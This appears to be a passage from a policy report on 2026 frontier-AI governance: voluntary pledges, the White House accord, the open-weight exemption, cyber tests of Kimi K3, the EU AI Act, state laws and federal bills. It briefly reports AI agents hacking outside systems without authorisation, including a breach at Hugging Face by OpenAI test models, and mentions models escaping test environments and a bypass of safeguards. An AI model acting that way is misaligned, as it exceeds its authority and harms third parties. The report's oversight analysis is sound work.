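Anthropic could have made the pledge conditional from the start by promising to pause if named rivals did the same. Roughly this type of agreement worked in the model by Han and colleagues, where developers commit in pairs and only those who break the agreement suffer. The warning in Anthropic's old text was conditional in a weaker way, because Anthropic alone decided when other developers' conduct released it from the pledge, and those developers had no obligations to Anthropic.

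The changelog in a later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four more revisions between 2 April and 8 July 2026, making nine versions in less than three years. Frequent revision isn't bad in itself, since a policy written for the models of 2023 would be out of date by now. Anthropic also keeps the old versions online, which is how critics could see what it had dropped. Its list includes marked-up copies showing the changes for several versions, but not for version 3.0, the most important revision.

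### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises with President Trump, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All of the companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments, and by the end of 2024 their published evidence of keeping them earned scores from 50% (Nvidia) to 83% (OpenAI).

The accord, whose text appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), describes four layers of control. First, each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensures that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team checks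 that these controls work and fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

This is a sensible structure, similar to how companies check their financial accounts. It also responds to the events of 2026 in a way that the review under Executive Order 14409 does not. The first layer is meant to detect a model that hacks when nobody asked it to, whereas the NSA's benchmark measures how well a model can hack. Because monitoring covers training, the accord also applies to models that a company uses internally and does not plan to release.

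No law enforces the agreement. The signatories agreed that they would carry out the steps whether or not they were required to, and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The signatories promise "robust" controls, but the text doesn't say what counts as robust. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so each company can hire its own auditor and two auditors may test different things. All six companies take on the same duties, although Nvidia mainly sells chips and the others mainly build models or products that use them. None of the four layers deals specifically with the theft of model weights,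 the weakest area in the study of the 2023 commitments.

The companies' first dated commitments came two months later. By then, *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported, Trump's Super Intelligence Force had adopted its charter and told the laboratories to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quoted the warning "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." On 3 December the force's chairs met representatives of the six companies. Besides the internal team, the auditor and the minimum standards, the companies agreed to announce a process for putting their internal controls into effect by 31 December. They would also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance, according to CNA.

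Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The meeting does make the accord easier to check, because a company without an auditor could say before 3 December that it was still looking, but from January it will be late. A company could still hire an auditor by 31 December and give it very little to examine. The deadlines so far cover setting up the controls, and none is for publishing what an auditor finds.

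### What makes a promise hold

Precise wording makes it easier to hold companies to their promises, and the 2023 commitments lacked it. Signatories promised to "protect children" and advance privacy, but Wang and colleagues, who scored the companies, struggled to say what would satisfy either promise. They gave Meta its point on children for working with organisations that fight child abuse, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. They named vague wording as a main cause of their disagreements about scores. A company has little to fear from an accusation that it broke its word if two careful readers of the same documents can't agree on whether it did.

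Anthropic's pledge to pause specified what the company would do and under what circumstances, but the company could change the text, and it did so openly before anybody could show a breach. A deadline would not have prevented this. Any promise a company makes to the public at large has the same weakness, because no other party has to agree to release the company from it. A government or a group of developers could require a notice period before a signatory weakens its policy, or require the others' consent. An outside reviewer might also publish an opinion on the change before it takes effect. Any of these measures would still let a company update its policy, but would make it harder to do so just as the policy began to constrain it.

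For promises that stay in force, the important question is what happens to a company that breaks them. A company that cares only about its own costs keeps a promise when

q × F > B

where B is what it saves by breaking the promise, q is the chance that somebody finds out, and F is what discovery would cost it. If breaking a promise saves a developer $10 million and discovery would cost it $40 million in lost business, the developer keeps the promise only if the chance of discovery is above 25%. An outside checker raises q. Penalties, lost contracts and public embarrassment raise F, but they do nothing if q is close to zero.

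For most of the 2023 commitments, q was close to zero because nobody had the job of checking and the companies didn't have to publish. The companies' record is consistent with this. They did what was cheap or good for business, such as joining a consortium or describing their models' abilities, but far fewer could show that they had done the things that cost money or exposed them to criticism. Other factors could also explain this record, including caution about disclosing security measures. There is also no good comparison with compulsory rules, and as of 2025 Wang and colleagues saw little evidence about how well either approach works for AI.

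The accord should raise q, at least inside the company, because an auditor and a board committee will both be looking for breaches. F is harder to judge. The Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that breaks a public promise, and the administration has shown that it can take a model off the market when it chooses. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. After an accident, a court might then ask a developer why it had no external auditor when its competitors had one. None of these three consequences is certain to follow a breach.

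The auditor is the part of the accord most likely to make a difference, as long as it isn't too dependent on the company that hires it. If a company can dismiss its auditor after a critical report and keep the report private, the audit serves only as advice. If the six companies publish their auditors' names, what each auditor had access to, and at least a summary of its conclusions, then customers, competitors and Congress can see who is falling short, and breaking the promise starts to have consequences. The companies can do this without a new law, and officials could add it to the next set of deadlines.

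## Developers and models that the scheme does not cover

A company that keeps every promise in the September accord makes only its own models safer, and someone who wants to misuse AI can use another company's model. The American review leaves out many models. A developer may refuse the review, or the government may never contact it. The administration exempted open-weight models, foreign laboratories have little reason to volunteer, and companies use some models internally before release or without ever releasing them.

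### Who is outside

The public doesn't know whether any American developer has refused the review under Executive Order 14409. CBS News points out that neither the administration nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive", but a company that declined could keep quiet. Refusals are easier to see in Europe, where Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

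An American company might hesitate to refuse its own government openly. Industry executives think bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, believes companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security, according to a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

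Other American companies are outside the framework because officials didn't invite them or because their models aren't advanced enough. More than ten companies sent people to the White House meeting on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that companies without an invitation remained uninformed about the framework, and that many with less advanced systems seemed likely to fall outside it. Some large companies may be outside it too. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not have to submit anything. xAI has a testing agreement with CAISI, so it could be exempt from the framework and still be covered by CAISI's review.

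A newcomer can also build a strong product without training a frontier model from scratch. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, based its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes this example from a November report by two House committees.

The scheme does not cover several foreign developers, including Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM). The review depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

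Even a participating company has models that officials may not see for a long time. At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged developers to share models as close to public release as possible. This makes the tests more accurate because officials examine nearly the same model that customers will use, but the company may already have been using it internally for months. The Hugging Face breach in July came from models that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by two of them between 9 and 13 July, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Officials might learn of such a breach from the incident reports that the Super Intelligence Force now demands, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

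### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework that officials presented in August added to the order's cyber threshold a requirement that the model be closed. Several news organisations confirmed through their own sources that open models are exempt. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, and Axios cites multiple sources briefed on the meetings. Ramkumar reports that American open models are exempt, and *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times, reports the same for Chinese ones. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

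The exemption may be temporary. Mitchell's sources said officials were already considering whether to add open models. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) says WIRED reported on 12 August that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities. A Russian account of the WIRED story, *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), gives Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as examples of that level. By 16 August the White House had not published a new text or a threshold for open models.

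Officials had several reasons to leave these models out. When they wrote the framework, open models were less capable than the best closed ones, which therefore posed the most urgent risks. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also told a security conference that the administration was interested in supporting American open models, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* describes the exemption as a possible sign of that interest. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft argue that open models increase competition and strengthen cyber defence. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off OpenAI's agents, which supports the point about defence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seem to worry less about Chinese competition than about a few closed developers dominating AI.

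The case for including open-weight models is that their developers can't switch off or update copies that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards. When officials objected to Fable 5, a closed model, Anthropic switched it off that evening and later restored it with a new classifier. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Dario Amodei has called for mandatory reviews of both.

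The exemption could also encourage a developer with a model near the threshold to publish the weights to avoid the review, which is the riskier choice if the model turns out to be dangerous. The WIRED plan would remove that incentive, provided officials set the threshold sensibly. Open models will eventually be "frontier-level" if the term means a fixed standard, such as what Mythos could do in 2026, but they may never qualify if it means the best that any model can currently do, because closed models will have improved by the time open models catch up. Axios' sources said the framework had no clear definition of "state-of-the-art".

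### How much protection outsiders take away

A simple formula gives a rough measure of what a review achieves:

reduction in risk = c × e × (1 − s)

Here c is the share of total risk that comes from covered models, e is the share of that risk that the review removes, and s is the share of that reduction lost because people who want to misuse AI switch to models the scheme does not cover. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the values in the table are illustrative.

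| Situation | c | e | s | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Voluntary review with better tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Compulsory review, foreign substitutes remain | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Compulsory review, most substitutes were domestic | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

In the voluntary scheme, covered models account for 80% of the risk and the review removes half of that, which would cut the total by 40%. But half of the gain is lost because misusers switch to other models, so the scheme cuts risk by 20%. The case for a mandatory rule depends heavily on whether those models are foreign or domestic. If misusers can still download a foreign model, a law that brings in the remaining domestic developers and raises c from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the reduction only to 22.5%. Better tests would achieve slightly more without any law. If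 misusers had instead been switching to domestic developers that refused the review, a law would leave them with fewer alternatives, and the reduction would rise to 36%.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA that don't screen their orders create the same problem for those that do. Stricter review can make the problem worse, because stronger safeguards on covered models push more people towards the alternatives. If better safeguards raise e from 0.5 to 0.8 but also raise s from 0.5 to 0.7, the reduction is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 19%, slightly less than before.

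The formula works best for deliberate misuse, where an attacker can switch to a model that the scheme doesn't cover. An AI agent that escapes from its developer's test environment doesn't switch models, so a review that prevents the escape keeps nearly all of its benefit. The formula also leaves out one of the main benefits of the American review, which is that defenders get early access to frontier models. If a bank uses this access to find and repair a flaw in its software, an attacker can't exploit that flaw with any model, covered or not. A scheme that gives defenders a head start can therefore remain more effective when some developers are outside it than one that relies on making each model refuse dangerous requests.

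### Testing models without the developer's help

Governments can test a model from a developer outside the scheme, without the developer's consent, once the model is available. Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model's hacking ability before the weights were published.

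The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes two tests that the institutes used. In the first, ExploitBench, models try to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and score points for how far they get. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never reached the highest level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target machine, while the American models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks.

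The second test simulates an attack on a company's network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American model finished it in six or seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it access to the network. Nobody was actively defending the simulated network, so attacking a real company would probably be harder.

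These results suggest that s varies a great deal between attackers, so an average across all of them would hide important differences. A criminal who wants to break into a poorly protected small business already has a usable but unreliable substitute for an American model, while one who needs to take full control of an up-to-date browser doesn't yet, at least on this evidence.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the testers from developing exploits or carrying out attacks. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers use versions with the safeguards on. The gap in what a misuser can get from the models may therefore be much smaller than the gap in their scores. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence.

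CAISI has also tested Chinese models on its own. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and CAISI warned that their security weaknesses and censorship could pose risks to developers and consumers. A later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used a "CCP alignment score" to compare the model with others such as OpenAI's GPT-5. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5, although it nearly matched the best American models in mathematics, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

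Tests like these give businesses and governments an independent check on a developer's claims. But they start only after the model's public release, and the testers have no relationship with the developer that would let them request fixes. The public may also see fewer results now that CAISI has stopped publishing its reports.

### The months before outsiders catch up

The capability lag is the time between when a capability appears in the leading models and when it appears in a model from a developer outside the scheme. In mid-2026 UK AISI estimated this lag for open-weight models on cyber tasks, using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were likely the best open-weight models at those tasks when they were released. Each performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching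 Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

Other estimates fall roughly in the same range. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of the lag for open-weight models is about four months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind the closed frontier overall, and at least four. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's estimate of eight months is longer than UK AISI's, perhaps because CAISI also tested mathematics, natural science, software development and abstract reasoning. Estimates of the trend also differ. CAISI shows Chinese models falling further behind, while an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap.

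The developer in the earlier example gave officials access on 30 January, a group of banks on 1 March and the public on 1 May. If an open-weight equivalent appears four to seven months after the public release, it arrives between 1 September and 1 December. Officials have seven to ten months to prepare, the banks have six to nine, and everyone else has four to seven. The government's 30 days account for only one of the officials' months. Most of the preparation time comes from the lag between the public release and the open-weight equivalent, which exists with or without a review. The review helps because defenders learn what is coming and some of them can start early.

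That time helps only organisations that use it to secure their systems. A large bank may repair its most important systems within weeks, but a rural hospital that rarely updates its software could be just as exposed in December as it was in May. The time also helps only if safeguards keep most attackers from using the closed model in the meantime. If somebody finds an easy way past them, attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight version.

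The estimates are of little use for judging other dangers. UK AISI's figure comes from cyber tasks, and a model could lag by a different amount in biology. Even an identical lag would give less protection there, because a software company can release a patch in days, while new vaccines and better detection of outbreaks take much longer. The estimates also compare only released models, so they don't show how far open models are behind the systems American companies use internally.

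Benchmarks can also make a developer outside the scheme look closer to the frontier than it is. Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot reported Kimi K3's scores at maximum effort, and he thinks the model probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use. He also points out that the lag is now shorter, but more happens each month. A four-month gap in 2026 could therefore represent a bigger difference in ability than a longer gap did a few years earlier.

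### Bans, chips and American alternatives

Governments can also restrict their own use of models from developers outside the scheme. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced in October, would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices. It would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on those models, according to MeriTalk. On its face, this would cover a product like Anysphere's coding model if it still relied on Kimi. The bill could protect federal data from a model with hidden weaknesses, but it would do very little about misuse, because criminals could still download the model.

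Axios reports that in 2025 the administration considered a broader restriction, an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department has also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access unless a company had a licence. Either measure could reduce ordinary business use, but neither would stop a determined attacker, because copies of the weights would remain available outside the United States.

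Chip controls are meant to limit the computing power a foreign laboratory has for training its next model. This could lengthen the lag, but it doesn't affect models the laboratory has already released. Enforcement is also difficult. In July, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. The Straits Times reported that it is unclear how many the government thinks Moonshot has, and that Moonshot has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips.

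Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling American models, which means training on their answers. A staged release may make this harder, because a competitor has fewer chances to collect a model's answers while only a small group of trusted partners can use it. The lag might then grow by some of the time that the public has to wait. Nobody has shown how large this effect is, and Mowshowitz thinks distillation explains only part of Kimi K3's performance.

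The House committees recommend action on chips and distillation, but also want the United States to build up its own open-weight industry. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security threats. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would bring some open models under review and might draw customers away from Chinese models. It would not improve the safeguards on Chinese models, and the paper concedes that few models would be good enough to compete, safe enough to publish and free of serious risk to their developers' intellectual property.

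### Does accepting a review put a company at a disadvantage?

Critics of regulation often point to Chinese competition. After Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks argued against slowing US AI development with excessive rules. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, made a narrower point, telling Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese open-source companies, which the administration probably doesn't want.

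Chinese models have gained American customers. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs work to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The House committees think OpenRouter's data could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because it excludes companies that run downloaded models on their own computers. But the data may overstate Chinese models' share of spending outside OpenRouter, because a service that makes it easy to switch models probably attracts customers who care a lot about price.

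The committees asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere how they choose models, and all three named performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, the small unit of text that developers charge for. Airbnb also said it could adapt open-weight models more freely. A review lasting up to 30 days has little effect on any of these factors. If an open-weight competitor is four to seven months behind, an American developer that accepts the full delay is still three to six months ahead when it releases its model.

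The delay matters more between American companies. If a domestic rival doesn't have to wait, a developer that waits a month can lose most of its time in the lead. Meta or xAI could gain this advantage if officials decided that their models weren't advanced enough for the framework. The disadvantage comes from covering some close competitors and not others, so a mandatory rule with the same threshold for all of them would mostly remove it. Such a rule would not change the price difference between American and Chinese models.

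Unpredictable government action may hurt American developers more than the review itself does. Officials cut off customers' access to Fable 5 overnight, but no government can switch off a model a company has already downloaded. This gives a business that can't tolerate interruptions a good reason to keep an open-weight model available, even if an American model is better.

Supporters of the review reply that participants gain their customers' trust. This could matter to banks and payment companies, which have to justify their choice of supplier. PYMNTS suggests that the exclusion of open models had started to matter to them. But the review gives buyers very little information, because the results are secret and companies don't have to disclose that they took part. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) says the main question for technology managers is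 how the review might affect release dates and product plans, not whether a developer participates.

DoorDash seems to manage without government approval of the models it uses. It told the House committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the model's files, and uses several overlapping guardrails. A company that takes these precautions with every model has less reason to pay extra for one that officials have examined in secret. The argument about trust would be stronger if the government published a list of the models it had tested and the types of risk it had looked for, which it could do without revealing the benchmark.

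## How mandatory rules work and where they stop

Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers that offer very large AI models there to assess the models' risks. California has regulated the largest developers since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. At least one bill in Congress generally would, and others would let officials or a judge stop a model already in use.

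### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places some duties on all "general-purpose" models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter ones on those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it.

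Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements unless their model has systemic risk. Developers outside the EU have the same duties if they offer the model in the EU.

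For the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models directly or through appointed experts, and require developers to fix, restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks up to €600 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

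The Act gives the Commission no set period for testing a model before release. At that stage, Commission officials rely on the developer's own assessment, and their strongest powers are most useful once customers have the model. CAISI, which cannot impose fines, may therefore see an American model before the Commission does.

### A voluntary code for a compulsory duty

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what counts as adequate security. Independent experts filled in the details in a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. By signing its safety chapter, developers of the largest models agree to write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The report describes the evaluations and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

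OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has to demonstrate its compliance to the Commission by other means. The Commission warned that companies outside the code might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. It must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that refuses to sign therefore loses some legal certainty and probably some staff time. These disadvantages were small in the first year, when the Commission could not impose fines, and now depend on how actively it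 investigates.

This gives European officials a backstop that the American review lacks, because a developer that declines the code still has the underlying legal duty.

### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't require an outside audit, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

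New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and also centres on published frameworks and incident reports. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before two House members released a bipartisan draft of a federal bill in June, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

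Utah nearly joined them with HB 286, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one.

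The state penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer could save $10 million by skipping part of its safety framework. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, so a company that cared only about the fine would break the rule even if it were certain to be caught. A prosecutor might find several violations in the same conduct, but it would take more than ten to outweigh the saving. California's law therefore depends on the company also fearing bad publicity, lawsuits or stricter rules. In the EU, the fine for a company of the size described above could be $600 million, and a 2% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it.

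### California's first year

SB 53 is partly an attempt to collect evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how the law is supposed to work. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain the power to verify their claims. The report calls the law a "critical first step" that will not and should not be the last. Its contributors include people who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports.

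After a year, basic questions are still open, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The report also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The events of 2026 are only limited evidence of whether the duty changed what companies do. Models broke into outside systems without authorisation, but these incidents don't count heavily against SB 53, since the law requires developers to plan for and report them and doesn't stop developers from testing or releasing a model. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, is more telling. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its reasons for a material change to its framework,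 but doesn't prevent the change.

A better test would be to repeat Wang and colleagues' scoring of companies against the 2023 White House commitments, in which companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they protect model weights, so their scores should have risen if the requirement worked. But even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to SB 53, because many of the same companies had signed the European code a few months earlier and the Seoul commitments before that. Comparing companies that had signed neither with those that had signed both would help separate the effects, though there may be too few large developers for a firm answer.

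### Three federal proposals

The table compares three proposals as they stood in early December 2026. Details of the American AI Security Act come from MeriTalk, those of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and those of Anthropic's draft from Baker Botts.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Main duties | Who could stop a model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
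| American AI Security Act | Developers of foundation models that the Commerce Department's rules would define | Give the NSA access before release, for 30 days with a possible 30 more | The NSA, in effect, since release generally depends on following its recommendations; the developer may go ahead if the government is late | Before two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Safety framework, annual audit and incident reports; continuing outside assessment for the largest | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order, with court review afterwards | Before House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
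| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Risk tests, safety plans, public reports and regular outside review | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A private draft shared with members of Congress |

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of the three. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows it going to committee on 23 July, whereas Crowell & Moring date its introduction to June. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June.

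Every developer above the computing threshold would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks, with some redactions. "Large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million in revenue, would also have to publish a framework and undergo an independent audit every year. Developers that have spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion would have to hire an independent verification organisation. The government would license these organisations, which could see unredacted records at any time and would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

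The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass. Many people would not accept that gamble, particularly if the developer's customers got most of the benefit and others bore most of the risk. The verifier would also have to estimate the 1% chance, and there is no established method for this.

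Under the bill, a verifier loses its licence if models it has approved turn out to have inadequate protection, unless it identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This should discourage verifiers from approving whatever their clients do. It could also encourage them to warn about everything, since an unnecessary warning puts their licences at much less risk than a missed danger. Developers might then struggle to tell which warnings are serious.

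### Stopping a model already in use

An export-control order took Fable 5 offline in June. The American AI Security Act would have let the NSA make recommendations on the model before its release, but MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no power to recall a model over a flaw found three days after release.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could have acted the same day if he had made a preliminary finding of an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a risk that the model would contribute materially to a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to do so by helping with a weapon, acting without human oversight or evading control. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if the danger was too close to wait.

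Anthropic argued in June that other public models could match what the bypass made possible. That argument might not have been enough under the bill, which excludes information only if it is available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Models from two companies could therefore both count as dangerous for giving the same help.

A provisional order would expire after 45 days, so Fable 5 could still have been offline for all 18 days. But the Secretary would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and justify it at a hearing if Anthropic asked for one. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

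Anthropic's own draft would protect developers more, because only a judge could halt the model. Judges can act quickly in emergencies, but the model would stay on sale while the Commerce Department prepared its case. Baker Botts points out that none of the recently disclosed incidents caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft covers foreseeable harm, so the government wouldn't have to wait for a disaster, but it would still have trouble arguing that an incident on the scale of the July breach at Hugging Face met the test.

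Either proposal would limit the government's use of improvised powers. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency order the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It may still allow an export-control letter that cites another reason, such as the danger of foreign military use. A week after the Fable episode, LawAI published commentary that saw the June draft as the first serious attempt to deal with these risks in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". But it advised Congress not to pass that draft without stronger federal powers and narrower limits on state law.

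### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to reach the required 290 and 67. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

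Some Republicans want an AI law. In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But around the end of that month, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Democratic Senator Mark Warner. Two of Warner's other bills passed the Senate, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

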